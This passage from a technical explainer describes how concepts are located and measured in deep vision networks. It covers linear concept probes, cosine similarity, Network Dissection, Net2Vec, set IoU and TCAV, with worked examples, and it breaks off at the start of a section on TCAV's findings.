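# Measuring Similarity and Other Properties of Learned Concepts in Deep Vision Networks

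## Concepts, activation spaces and the properties that can be measured

A deep vision network turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of a traffic sign or the position of a pedestrian, by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these intermediate numbers represent, by adjusting the network's weights until its predictions match the correct answers. Even so, researchers have found that familiar concepts such as "leg", "striped" or "the digit 3" often correspond to particular directions or regions in the space of these numbers. Concept analysis is the part of explainable artificial intelligence that looks for such correspondences and measures their properties.

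The field grew quickly after 2017, when Bau and colleagues matched single filters of vision networks with human concepts. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods and defines the field as the study of whether a layer's output contains information about a concept, how well and in what way it does so, and with which properties. All the measures introduced below appear in that review. Much of the interest comes from safety engineering. Schwalbe worked at Continental, a supplier to the car industry, and a company that needs a network to detect pedestrians has to know more about the network than its score on a test set.

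### From an image to activation maps

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels wide and three high. The network places each filter on every position of the grid in turn, multiplies the numbers under it by the weights and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. The results form a new grid, called the filter's activation map.

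A 3 × 3 filter might have weights of 1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and -1 in the right. On a patch of a greyscale image with brightness 9 in the left column and 1 in the right, the weighted sum is 3 × 9 - 3 × 1 = 24. On a patch of uniform brightness, the sum is 0. The filter's activation map therefore has high values along edges that go from bright on the left to dark on the right, and low values elsewhere. Filters in later layers take the activation maps of earlier layers as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures, and eventually to objects such as wheels.

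Many networks also shrink the maps between layers. The usual method, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. After three such steps, a 48 × 48 pixel image produces 6 × 6 maps, and each position on a map corresponds to a patch of the image at least eight pixels wide. A layer with 64 filters at this stage outputs 64 of these maps.

Researchers treat the numbers as coordinates of a point in a vector space, called the layer's activation space. The number of coordinates depends on how much of the output they take at once. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens the whole layer into one list, which in this example gives a single point with 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 coordinates for each image. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) takes one map position at a time, so each image gives 36 points,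 each with 64 coordinates, one per filter. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) uses an intermediate window of 3 × 4 positions.

A point for the whole layer supports a statement about the whole image ("there are stripes"). Points for single positions also show where in the image the stripes are, but each covers very little of the surroundings. Vectors from spaces of different sizes are not directly comparable. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, notes this as a drawback of fitting the window to each concept, because although the fit may improve, the vectors for "leg" and "eye" then no longer have the same shape.

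### Concepts and concept models

In this field, a concept is a notion with a natural-language name that applies to an image or part of one. It can be a scene, an object (person), a part (head), a material (wooden), a texture (striped) or a colour (green). The classes that a network outputs are also concepts, but the interesting concepts are mostly those it does not output. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs detections of people but not of knees, so we have to examine its layers to find out whether anything in them corresponds to a knee.

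To look for a concept in a network, researchers leave the network unchanged and train a second, far smaller model on the outputs of one layer. This concept model, or probe, learns to distinguish activations from examples with the concept from those without it. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts "concept present" if the total is above zero.

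A layer with only two filters is enough to show the geometry. Suppose patches that show a wheel give the points (3, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 3), while patches without a wheel give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). A concept model with weights (2, 1) and constant -5 separates them. The point (3, 2) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 - 5 = 3, and the other two wheel patches score 4 each. The patches without a wheel score -2, -3 and -3. The points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line, and the weight vector (2, 1) is perpendicular to that line and points to the wheel side. Adding (2, 1) to the point (1, 1) gives (3, 2) and raises the score from -2 to 3. In a real layer with 64 or 2,304 coordinates, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, but the arithmetic stays the same.

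The weight vector is the concept vector. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the name "concept activation vector", define it as the vector perpendicular (normal) to the separating hyperplane. Schwalbe and Schels also require that the position of an activation along the vector correlate highly with the presence of the concept. This condition matters because training always returns a vector, even, as Kim and colleagues point out, for a randomly chosen set of images. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a hyperplane can split sixty points in general position into any two groups, so thirty pictures of stripes and thirty random pictures are separable even if the layer encodes no information about stripes. Testing whether the concept model found the concept therefore requires images that it did not see in training.

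A simple concept model also makes the results easier to interpret. A large model could learn to detect wheels from whatever raw information the layer still carries, so its success would provide little evidence about how the network represents them. A linear model can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations, but it may miss a concept that the layer encodes in a more complex way, such as in several separate clusters.

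These methods assume that a researcher has already chosen the concept and collected examples of it. Depending on the method, each example has either a yes-or-no label for the whole image or a mask marking the pixels that belong to the concept. The sets can be small (Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 images from a search engine), but researchers find only the concepts they thought to look for. Other methods start without labels. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best known, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It cuts images of one class into segments, passes the segments through the network, and groups those whose activations lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept, and the centre of the group serves as its concept vector. A person then has to look at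 each group and decide whether it shows a concept that can be named, and if so, which one.

### Three ways to compare two vectors

Once two concepts have vectors in the same space, one can measure how close the vectors are. Schwalbe found three measures in the literature she reviewed.

- The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … Linear concept models use it to compute their scores.
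- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two endpoints, the square root of (a₁ - b₁)² + (a₂ - b₂)² + … Methods that group activations, such as ACE, mostly rely on it.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It equals the cosine of the angle between them.

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, and the L2 distance is √2, about 1.41. The table shows this example alongside three other vectors.

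| Compared with a = (3, 4) | Dot product | L2 distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = (4, 3) | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| b ten times longer: (40, 30) | 240 | 45.2 | 0.96 |
| (-4, 3), at a right angle | 0 | 7.07 | 0 |
| (-3, -4), opposite direction | -25 | 10 | -1 |

Making b ten times longer increases the L2 distance from 1.41 to about 45 but does not change the cosine. This insensitivity to length is an advantage when comparing the weight vectors of linear concept models. The wheel model above would draw the same line with weights (20, 10) and constant -50, so the direction of its weight vector helps locate the boundary between wheel and no wheel, but the length does not. For group centres, however, the length can carry information because it reflects how strongly the filters responded.

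Cosine similarity ranges from -1 to 1. (Schwalbe's review gives the range as 0 to 1, which is a slip, since the same passage gives -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.) It cannot be negative between averages of non-negative activations, but it can be negative between the weight vectors of two concept models, because those weights can be negative.

Moving an activation along the vector of concept A changes the concept model's score for concept B in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. The score for B rises if their cosine similarity is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. How large a similarity must be to stand out from chance depends on the number of dimensions in the space. Two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.13 of zero in 64 dimensions and within about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, so a similarity of 0.1 is unremarkable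 in 64 dimensions but far outside chance in 2,304.

Inferring that two concepts have similar meanings because their vectors are similar requires a further assumption. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, along with the assumption that a single point can represent a concept. Both are common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses cosine similarity, to compare individual components of networks. But vectors can be similar for reasons other than meaning. Hands and arms appear together in most photographs, so a concept model meant to learn "hand" may partly learn "arm", and its vector will then be close to the one for "arm", whatever the two words mean.

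### What one can measure

Similarity is one property among several. The following six recur throughout the literature.

| Property | The question it answers | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding quality | How well does the layer encode the concept? | Best score of a concept model on new images |
| Similarity | Does the layer encode two concepts in similar ways? | Cosine similarity or L2 distance of their vectors |
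| Sparsity | How many filters does the encoding need? | Number of weights that the concept vector cannot do without |
| Influence on the output | Does the prediction change when the concept becomes stronger? | Rate of change of the output along the concept vector |
| Stability | Does repeated training lead to the same result? | Agreement between vectors, or their effects, over several runs |
| Completeness | How much of what the network needs for its task does a set of concepts cover? | Loss of performance when the decision may use only these concepts |

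Embedding quality comes first in practice because most of the other properties depend on it. If the concept model for "foot" barely beats guessing, its vector has a largely arbitrary direction, and the cosine between that vector and the one for "leg" is meaningless. Embedding quality is the concept model's accuracy for yes-or-no labels and usually its set IoU for masks, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas. A high score on new images is good evidence that the layer contains the information, but a low score can result from noisy labels or a badly trained concept model as well as from a missing concept.

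A concept's embedding quality can differ from its influence on later layers. For example, a layer may encode the colour of a pedestrian's coat very clearly while later layers do not use it, as one would hope. An auditor who measured only embedding quality might therefore raise a false alarm, while measuring only influence would not show how reliably the concept vector identifies coats of that colour.

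Sparsity can be measured per filter or per concept. Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts a single filter takes part in, and took a high count as a sign that the filter is hard to interpret. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many filters a single concept needs. In the wheel example, the vector (2, 1) uses both filters, and a vector (2, 0) would use one.

Linear concept models are particularly prone to instability. Schwalbe attributes this to their dependence on the few examples nearest the boundary, since removing one of them may tilt the hyperplane. She adds that an unstable vector can also result from a badly defined concept, so the method may not be at fault.

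Her catalogue also contains some rarer measures. Misprediction overlap is the share of test images on which at least a given number of relevant concept models are wrong at once, which matters when a decision relies on several of them. Intervention scores apply to networks whose decisions must go through a layer of named concepts. They measure how much the final answers improve when the correct concepts replace the predicted ones.

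### Checking a network against human knowledge

Measurements like these become useful for safety when someone has stated what the result should be. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the system and the requirements themselves suit the intended use. Suppose a detector is required to find 99% of all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in a certain collection of images. Engineers verify this by counting how many of those pedestrians the detector finds. For validation, they ask whether the collection resembles the roads on which the car will drive, and whether 50 pixels leaves enough distance to brake.

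Some requirements can be stated without concepts. For example, one can require that a prediction stay the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, and mathematical methods can prove this for certain networks. Wörmann and colleagues remark that such methods do not directly apply to requirements that express knowledge about the world.

A simple example of such knowledge is that a head usually belongs to a person. This matters when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked car and the camera may capture little but the head. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, explain why nobody can check rules of this kind on a standard detector. The rule relates heads to persons, but the detector reports only persons. Its output covers a handful of classes and no body parts, because labelling more would cost too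 much. Neither the input pixels nor the values the network computes between input and output are labelled with concepts such as "head".

A concept model for "head", attached to one of the layers, supplies the other. Wherever it detects a head and the detector finds no person nearby, the network breaks the rule, and the detector may have missed someone. This check needs no correct answer for the image, so it can run while the car is driving. However, a violation does not prove an error. The rule is only usually true, and a face on an advertising poster breaks it harmlessly. The concept model may also have classified a football as a head.

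Rules are only one form of such knowledge. In her dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) also checks whether a network encodes the concepts its task requires, whether its representation of a body part stays the same when the person appears larger or smaller, and whether concepts that people consider related have similar vectors.

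## Overlap, sparsity and similarity in Net2Vec

Researchers first measured overlap, sparsity and similarity for visual concepts in two papers from 2017 and 2018. Both papers mainly examine AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers named conv1 to conv5, and both rely on images that people labelled in detail. The papers' definitions have lasted better than their particular results, and later methods have replaced many of the steps. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, names filters using a network trained on both images and text. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes it as an extension of the 2017 method.

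### Scoring one filter at a time

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked whether single filters in a trained network match concepts that people can name. No existing collection had labels for enough concepts, so they merged five into Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Broden has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, probably because a word such as "skyscraper" can name both an object and a scene.) Most labels are masks, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The number of images per concept varies widely, averaging 59,250 for a colour, 854 for a part and 38 for a scene.

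The method treats each filter as a possible detector for every concept. It runs all the images through the network and collects the filter's activations at every map position. The maps in conv5 have 13 × 13 positions, so 60,000 images give about ten million values per filter. The method then sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values, about 50,000, exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. The filter's mask consists of every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

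Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well this mask matches the concept's mask. It is the number of pixels that lie in both masks, divided by the number that lie in at least one. Bau and colleagues sum each count over all images that have a label from the concept's category, then divide. They call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a filter passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the concept with the highest IoU.

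High scores are often impossible here, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. The threshold limits a filter's mask to about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept such as "sky" covers 5%, a filter that responds only to sky cannot score above 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show leading filters for house, dog, train, plant and airplane in three larger networks, with scores from 0.06 to 0.29. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

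In a result list from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, 102 of the 256 filters in one conv5 layer pass the cut-off. They cover only 64 concepts because several filters can match the same one (six match "grass"). The other 154 do not match any Broden concept well, although some may respond to concepts that Broden lacks.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For each filter of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether the label described most of those regions. Among the conv5 filters whose meaning people could agree on, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The gap was wider in conv1, at 37% and 82%, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early filters detect.

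Concepts might match almost any direction in activation space, in which case random mixtures of filters would match them as often as single filters do. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional space of conv5, so that each new axis combined all the old filters. Later layers can reverse such a rotation exactly, so the network can still make the same predictions. However, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. An extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single filters are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. Even so, the filter that best detects "dog" may miss most dogs.

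### Learning a weight for every filter

*Net2Vec* argues that a layer with 256 filters has too few to give each of a thousand concepts its own, so the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learned how much every filter in a layer should contribute to each of the 682 Broden concepts that have masks. They mostly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. The procedure for one concept and one layer has five steps.

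1. Run the images that contain the concept through the network and record the layer's activation maps.
2. Replace each activation with 1 if it is among that filter's highest 0.5%, and with 0 otherwise.
3. At each position, multiply these ones and zeros by the filters' weights and add up the products.
4. Convert each sum into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Numbers above 0.5 mean "concept present". Enlarging the result to image size gives the predicted mask.
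5. Compare the prediction with the correct mask, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat.

The prediction for image x is M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]), where Aₖ is the activation map of filter k, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. If three filters have weights 2, 1 and -1.5, a position where only the first and third pass their thresholds has a sum of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.62, which puts it in the predicted mask. A position where only the third passes has a sum of -1.5 and a prediction of 0.18, so it falls outside the mask.

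If only one weight in this concept vector is nonzero, the procedure reduces to single-filter scoring, which makes the two approaches easy to compare. Schwalbe later found that the thresholds are not needed, because leaving them out had no effect on test performance.

The training loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy. For a pixel with correct label y (1 for the concept, 0 for the rest) and prediction M, it is

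−[α · y · log M + (1 − α) · (1 − y) · log(1 − M)],

summed over the pixels and averaged over the images. (The equation in the paper lacks the logarithms, but the text calls the loss a binary cross-entropy, which has them.) The factor α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. For a concept that fills 2% of the image, α is 0.98, so an error on a concept pixel counts 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times as much as the same error on the background. Without this correction, an empty mask would be right for 98% of the pixels, and training might settle for it.

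All the training images for a mask contain the concept. The model for "dog" therefore has to distinguish the dog from the sofa or the lawn in the same picture, but is never trained on a picture with a cat and no dog.

Fong and Vedaldi also trained a second kind of concept vector to detect whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. This version averages each filter's activations over the whole map, multiplies the averages by weights, and adds a constant before applying the sigmoid. Because it needs no masks, it also works for scenes and textures, for a total of 1,189 concepts. Training here draws equally from images with and without the concept, so the model for "dog" does have to reject images of cats.

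### Set IoU

*Net2Vec* scores predicted masks by set IoU, which pools the pixels of all images before dividing:

set IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where M is the predicted mask, L is the correct one, and both sums run over the images. Suppose the concept appears in two images.

| | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, large object | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Image 2, small object | 0 | 10 | 0 |
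| Both images pooled | 80 | 110 | 0.73 |

The set IoU is 0.73, but the mean of the two separate scores is 0.40. If the model instead found the small object (8 out of 10) and missed the large one (0 out of 100), the mean would still be 0.40, but the set IoU would fall to 8 / 110 = 0.07. Pooling weights each image in proportion to its union, so large objects dominate. This can be desirable because a tiny change in the mask can move the IoU of an object a few pixels wide from 0 to 1. In a pedestrian detector, however, the small objects are the people farthest away, and a concept model could miss nearly all of them and still have a fairly high set IoU.

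Schwalbe's remark that set IoU penalises errors on small objects more than errors on large ones seems to contradict this, but she is comparing errors of the same size. If a predicted mask is off by one position, a 2 × 2 object has an intersection of 2 and a union of 6, for an IoU of 0.33. With the same shift, a 10 × 10 object has an IoU of 90 / 110, or 0.82. A test set with only small objects will therefore have a low set IoU even if the model is no less precise, whereas in a mixed set the small objects hardly affect the result.

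Pooling also hides how performance varies between images. When Fong and Vedaldi calculated IoU separately for each image, the best single filter scored zero on many images of dogs and trains, often because no activation reached the threshold. They therefore proposed showing example images from each tenth of the score range. Showing only the images that activate a filter most strongly, as is customary, can be misleading even at the top of that range. When images are ranked by how strongly they activate the filter that best matches "train", the first image of a train comes 27th.

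*Net2Vec* computes IoU only over images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images do not lower the score. A filter that marks every farm animal can therefore score well for "sheep". Network Dissection would count the filter's responses to cows in images without sheep as errors, so the two papers' IoU values are not directly comparable.

### One filter or many

On average, combinations of filters outperformed the best single filter in every layer and on both tasks. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination was at least as good.

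| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting masks | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Classifying whole images | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Some improvements from combining filters were large, up to 0.4 in set IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. Even colours, which one might expect a single filter to capture, scored up to four times higher with a combination.

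The threshold accounts for part of this advantage in the mask task. A single filter can mark only about 0.5% of all positions, however large the concept is, while a combination can mark every position where any of its positively weighted filters exceeds its threshold. For big objects, more filters would therefore help even if they all responded to the same concept. The comparison on whole images avoids this problem because it uses no thresholds, and combinations also did better than single filters there, for 85% to 90% of concepts.

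A combination of filters can always match a single filter by setting the other weights to zero, so training must be the cause when it does worse. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of these failures to a lack of data. Of the 133 failures in conv5 on the whole-image task, 103 involved concepts that appeared in at most 20 images. In the mask task, many failures involved objects that fill less than 1% of the image, about one or two positions on a 13 × 13 map. Scores for parts averaged less than 0.05, no better than the score of a mask that covers the whole image, until Schwalbe changed the training settings.

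Set IoU also depends on the resolution of the maps. The last layer of GoogLeNet (7 × 7 maps) scored lower than the last convolutional layer (14 × 14 maps) of VGG16, a shallower classifier. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 maps scored higher than VGG16. A difference in set IoU between two layers may therefore come from the size of their maps rather than from how well they encode the concept.

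Combining filters improved results by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks that learned from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the sound that accompanies a video. Fong and Vedaldi infer that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters. This is consistent with Network Dissection, which found few object detectors in such networks.

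### How many filters a concept needs

To measure sparsity, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the 256 filters in conv5 by the absolute value of their weights, kept the top F, and trained new weights for only those filters. Average performance on masks peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. On whole images, scenes came close to their best performance with about 15 filters, while most other categories needed up to 50. By this measure, an object uses roughly 6% of the layer's filters.

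Scores for parts and materials peaked at 8 filters and fell as more became available. The extra weights could have stayed at zero, so the decline comes from the difficulty of training. The peak may therefore reflect a limit of training rather than the number of filters the network uses. Individual concepts also differed from the averages. "Airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more filters, "bird" and "cow" declined slightly after an early peak, and "TV monitor" declined steeply.

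Ranking filters by weight can also miss a smaller set that would work equally well. If two filters are near-duplicates, training may split the weight between them, which moves both down the list. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of filters needed for a given performance. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) adopts one of these counts in a comparison method called Net2Vec-16, which allows each concept vector only 16 non-zero weights.

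### Filters shared between concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each filter was the best single match for a concept. In conv1, about 15% of the filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the mask task, while many filters in the other layers were the best match for none.

Some sharing is unavoidable, as conv1 has 64 filters for 682 concepts, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. The count also includes meaningless matches, because every concept has a best filter even if no filter responds to it. *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, by Fong and Vedaldi, gives the full lists. Filter 19 in conv1 is the best match for 25 concepts, with scores from 0.25 for "aquarium" to 0.0000 for "wave".

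A stricter criterion provides better evidence. Thirteen of the 256 filters in conv5 had a set IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts, on both the training images and new ones. Filter 66 scored 0.21 for "sheep", 0.21 for "horse" and 0.20 for "cow", and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. Filter 32 scored 0.31 for "swimming pool" and 0.26 for both "aquarium" and "pool table", perhaps because all three have large, smooth blue or green surfaces. Filter 55 responds to both "tunnel" and "washer".

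If these readings are correct, each filter detects one consistent visual pattern that has no name in Broden. If Broden included "torso of a grazing animal" as a concept, filter 66 might count as specific to one concept. The number of concepts per filter therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as the network, which weakens the case for using it to compare how interpretable filters are.

In conv5, filters with a higher set IoU for a concept tended to have larger positive weights in that concept's vector. This correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for 82% of the concepts in conv5, but for only 47% in conv1. Some of this difference comes from the number of filters, because a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at this level with conv5's 256 filters, while with conv1's 64 filters it has to reach about 0.32.

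### Which concepts lie close together

Fong and Vedaldi compared the concept vectors by cosine similarity. The table shows the nearest neighbours for several concepts in conv5. "Mask vectors" come from predicting masks, and "image vectors" come from classifying whole images.

| Concept | Nearest mask vectors | Nearest image vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
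| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| bedroom | no masks available | headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

These values are far above chance. Among 681 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.2. But random directions are a weak baseline, since all concept vectors from one layer may have something in common. Similarities between unrelated concepts, such as "dog" and "bookcase", would be a better comparison, but the paper lists only the closest neighbours.

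Fong and Vedaldi also divided the 682 mask vectors into 50 clusters. Some are easy to interpret. One contains "mountain", "rock", "cliff", "ruins", "trench" and "badlands", and another has "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep" and several of their body parts. The largest is a jumble of more than a hundred concepts, including "teapot", "trouser", "aircraft carrier" and "fog bank". It also contains "clouds", which should be close to "cloud", but "cloud" is in a different cluster with "sky". Many of the concepts in the large cluster are rare or small, so their models may have learned too little for the directions of their vectors to mean much.

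Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted mask vectors, similar to calculations in language models, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the one for "queen". The nearest concept to grass + blue − green was "sky" (0.17), followed by "patio" and "greenhouse" (0.10 each). For tree − wood it was "plant" (0.36), and for person − torso it was "foot" (0.12), with "grass" third (0.09).

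Schwalbe credits *Net2Vec* with the first evidence that concept vectors in vision networks behave like word vectors. The evidence from vector arithmetic is weak. If the scores are cosines, like those for the neighbours, the 0.17 for "sky" is no higher than the best match expected among random directions. A random direction would be unlikely to have "sky" in particular as its closest match, so the result may still be more than luck. But *Net2Vec* gives only four such calculations and no success rate over a larger set. It also does not list the neighbours of "tree" alone, which may well include "plant" even without subtracting "wood".

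### Similar meaning or shared scenes

The nearest neighbours of "dog" depend on the task. They are other animals for the mask vectors and parts of a dog for the image vectors. Fong and Vedaldi describe this as a difference between belonging to the same category and belonging to the same whole, but the way they trained the vectors suggests a simpler explanation.

Most pictures with a headboard also show a bedroom, so the whole-image labels for "headboard" and "bedroom" agree on nearly every image. If they agreed on every image, the two models would receive the same training data and learn nearly the same vector, even if the layer encoded the two concepts in entirely separate filters. The cosine of 0.90 between the two vectors is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents either concept. Fong and Vedaldi observe that image vectors are more sensitive to context. In a two-dimensional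 plot of these vectors, sheep, cows and horses form one group, the indoor animals (cats and dogs) form another, and birds appear near airplanes.

Mask vectors are less prone to this problem because the model has to separate the object from the rest of its own scene. Dogs and horses seldom appear in the same photograph, so a cosine of 0.73 more likely reflects similar appearance, such as fur and four legs. But the dog model never had to reject an animal in a picture without dogs, so nothing in its training would move its vector away from the "cat" vector, even if the layer held enough information to distinguish the two. The value of 0.81 may therefore overstate how similarly the layer encodes cats and dogs.

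A comparison with language resources does not settle the matter. Fong and Vedaldi calculated the cosine between every pair of 501 concepts in each set of vectors, then summed the squared differences between the cosines of different sets. They included vectors based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, and Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text. Image vectors were closer to both than mask vectors were. But Word2Vec also relies on context. It gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, and "bed" and "pillow" occur in similar surroundings in sentences, as the objects do in photographs. WordNet does not have this weakness, but the sum of squared differences also depends on the general level of the cosines, so a set with mostly low cosines can be closer to WordNet without ranking the pairs any better.

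A direct test would need pictures without the usual combinations, such as headboards in a warehouse and bedrooms with a mattress on the floor. If the cosine of 0.90 fell sharply after training on these pictures, that would mean shared scenes had produced much of it. Fong and Vedaldi did not run this test, but later experiments showed that concept vectors also encode features that merely accompany the concept.

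## How strongly a concept affects the output: TCAV and completeness

A layer can encode a concept well even if the concept has no effect on the prediction. In the two-filter example from the first section, the concept vector for "wheel" is (2, 1), and the concept model separates wheels from everything else. Suppose the later layers compute the score for the class "car" as a₁ − 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two filters. Adding the concept vector to the activations makes them more wheel-like, but the car score changes by 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

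This can easily happen in real networks. Early layers pass on much of the image, including details that later layers discard, and a layer shared by a thousand classes must carry information that most of them do not need. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding the shortcuts that networks rely on, describes this as a gap between a concept being decodable and the network using it. Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure a network's use of a concept.

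### The TCAV score

TCAV needs a concept, such as "striped", and a class, such as "zebra". It has three steps.

1. Collect images of the concept and a set of random images, and train a linear concept model to separate their activations in one layer. Scale its weight vector to length 1. The result is the concept vector v.
2. For every image of the class, calculate how fast the class score rises when the image's activation moves along v.
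3. Count the share of these images for which the score rises.

The class score is the network's output for the class before it is converted into a probability. If f(x) is the activation for image x, and h is the function that the later layers compute from an activation to the class score, the rate in step 2 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h gives how fast the class score rises with each coordinate of the activation. Its dot product with v is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity, S(x). The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with S(x) > 0.

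Suppose a layer has two filters and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Three zebra images might give the following values.

| Image | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = −1.0 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The gradients differ between images because the later layers replace negative sums with zero, and which sums are negative depends on the image. If only a weighted sum lies between the layer and the class score, every image has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

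According to *α-TCAV* (2026), values near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, values near 0.5 a neutral one and values near 0 a mostly negative one. But the score only counts signs, so it measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, and not by how much. A sensitivity of 0.001 on every image would give a perfect 1. The wheel concept above, with a sensitivity of exactly zero, would get a TCAV score of 0, as if wheels always counted against "car". (Exact zeros are rare in real networks.)

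### Testing the score against chance

A vector trained on random images can also have a high TCAV score. Images of the same class often have similar gradients, so a random direction may well raise the class score for nearly all of them or for nearly none. The high and low scores should average out to 0.5 over many random vectors, but a single score of 0.9 is little evidence that a concept affects the class score.

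Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, using the same concept images but new random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the p-value threshold, for instance from 0.05 to 0.025. Their software reports the average score over the runs, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) calls the multi-run TCAV score.

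The test filtered out at least one misleading result. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, some vectors for "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but they failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so it cannot show whether different pictures of stripes would change the score.

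### What TCAV found

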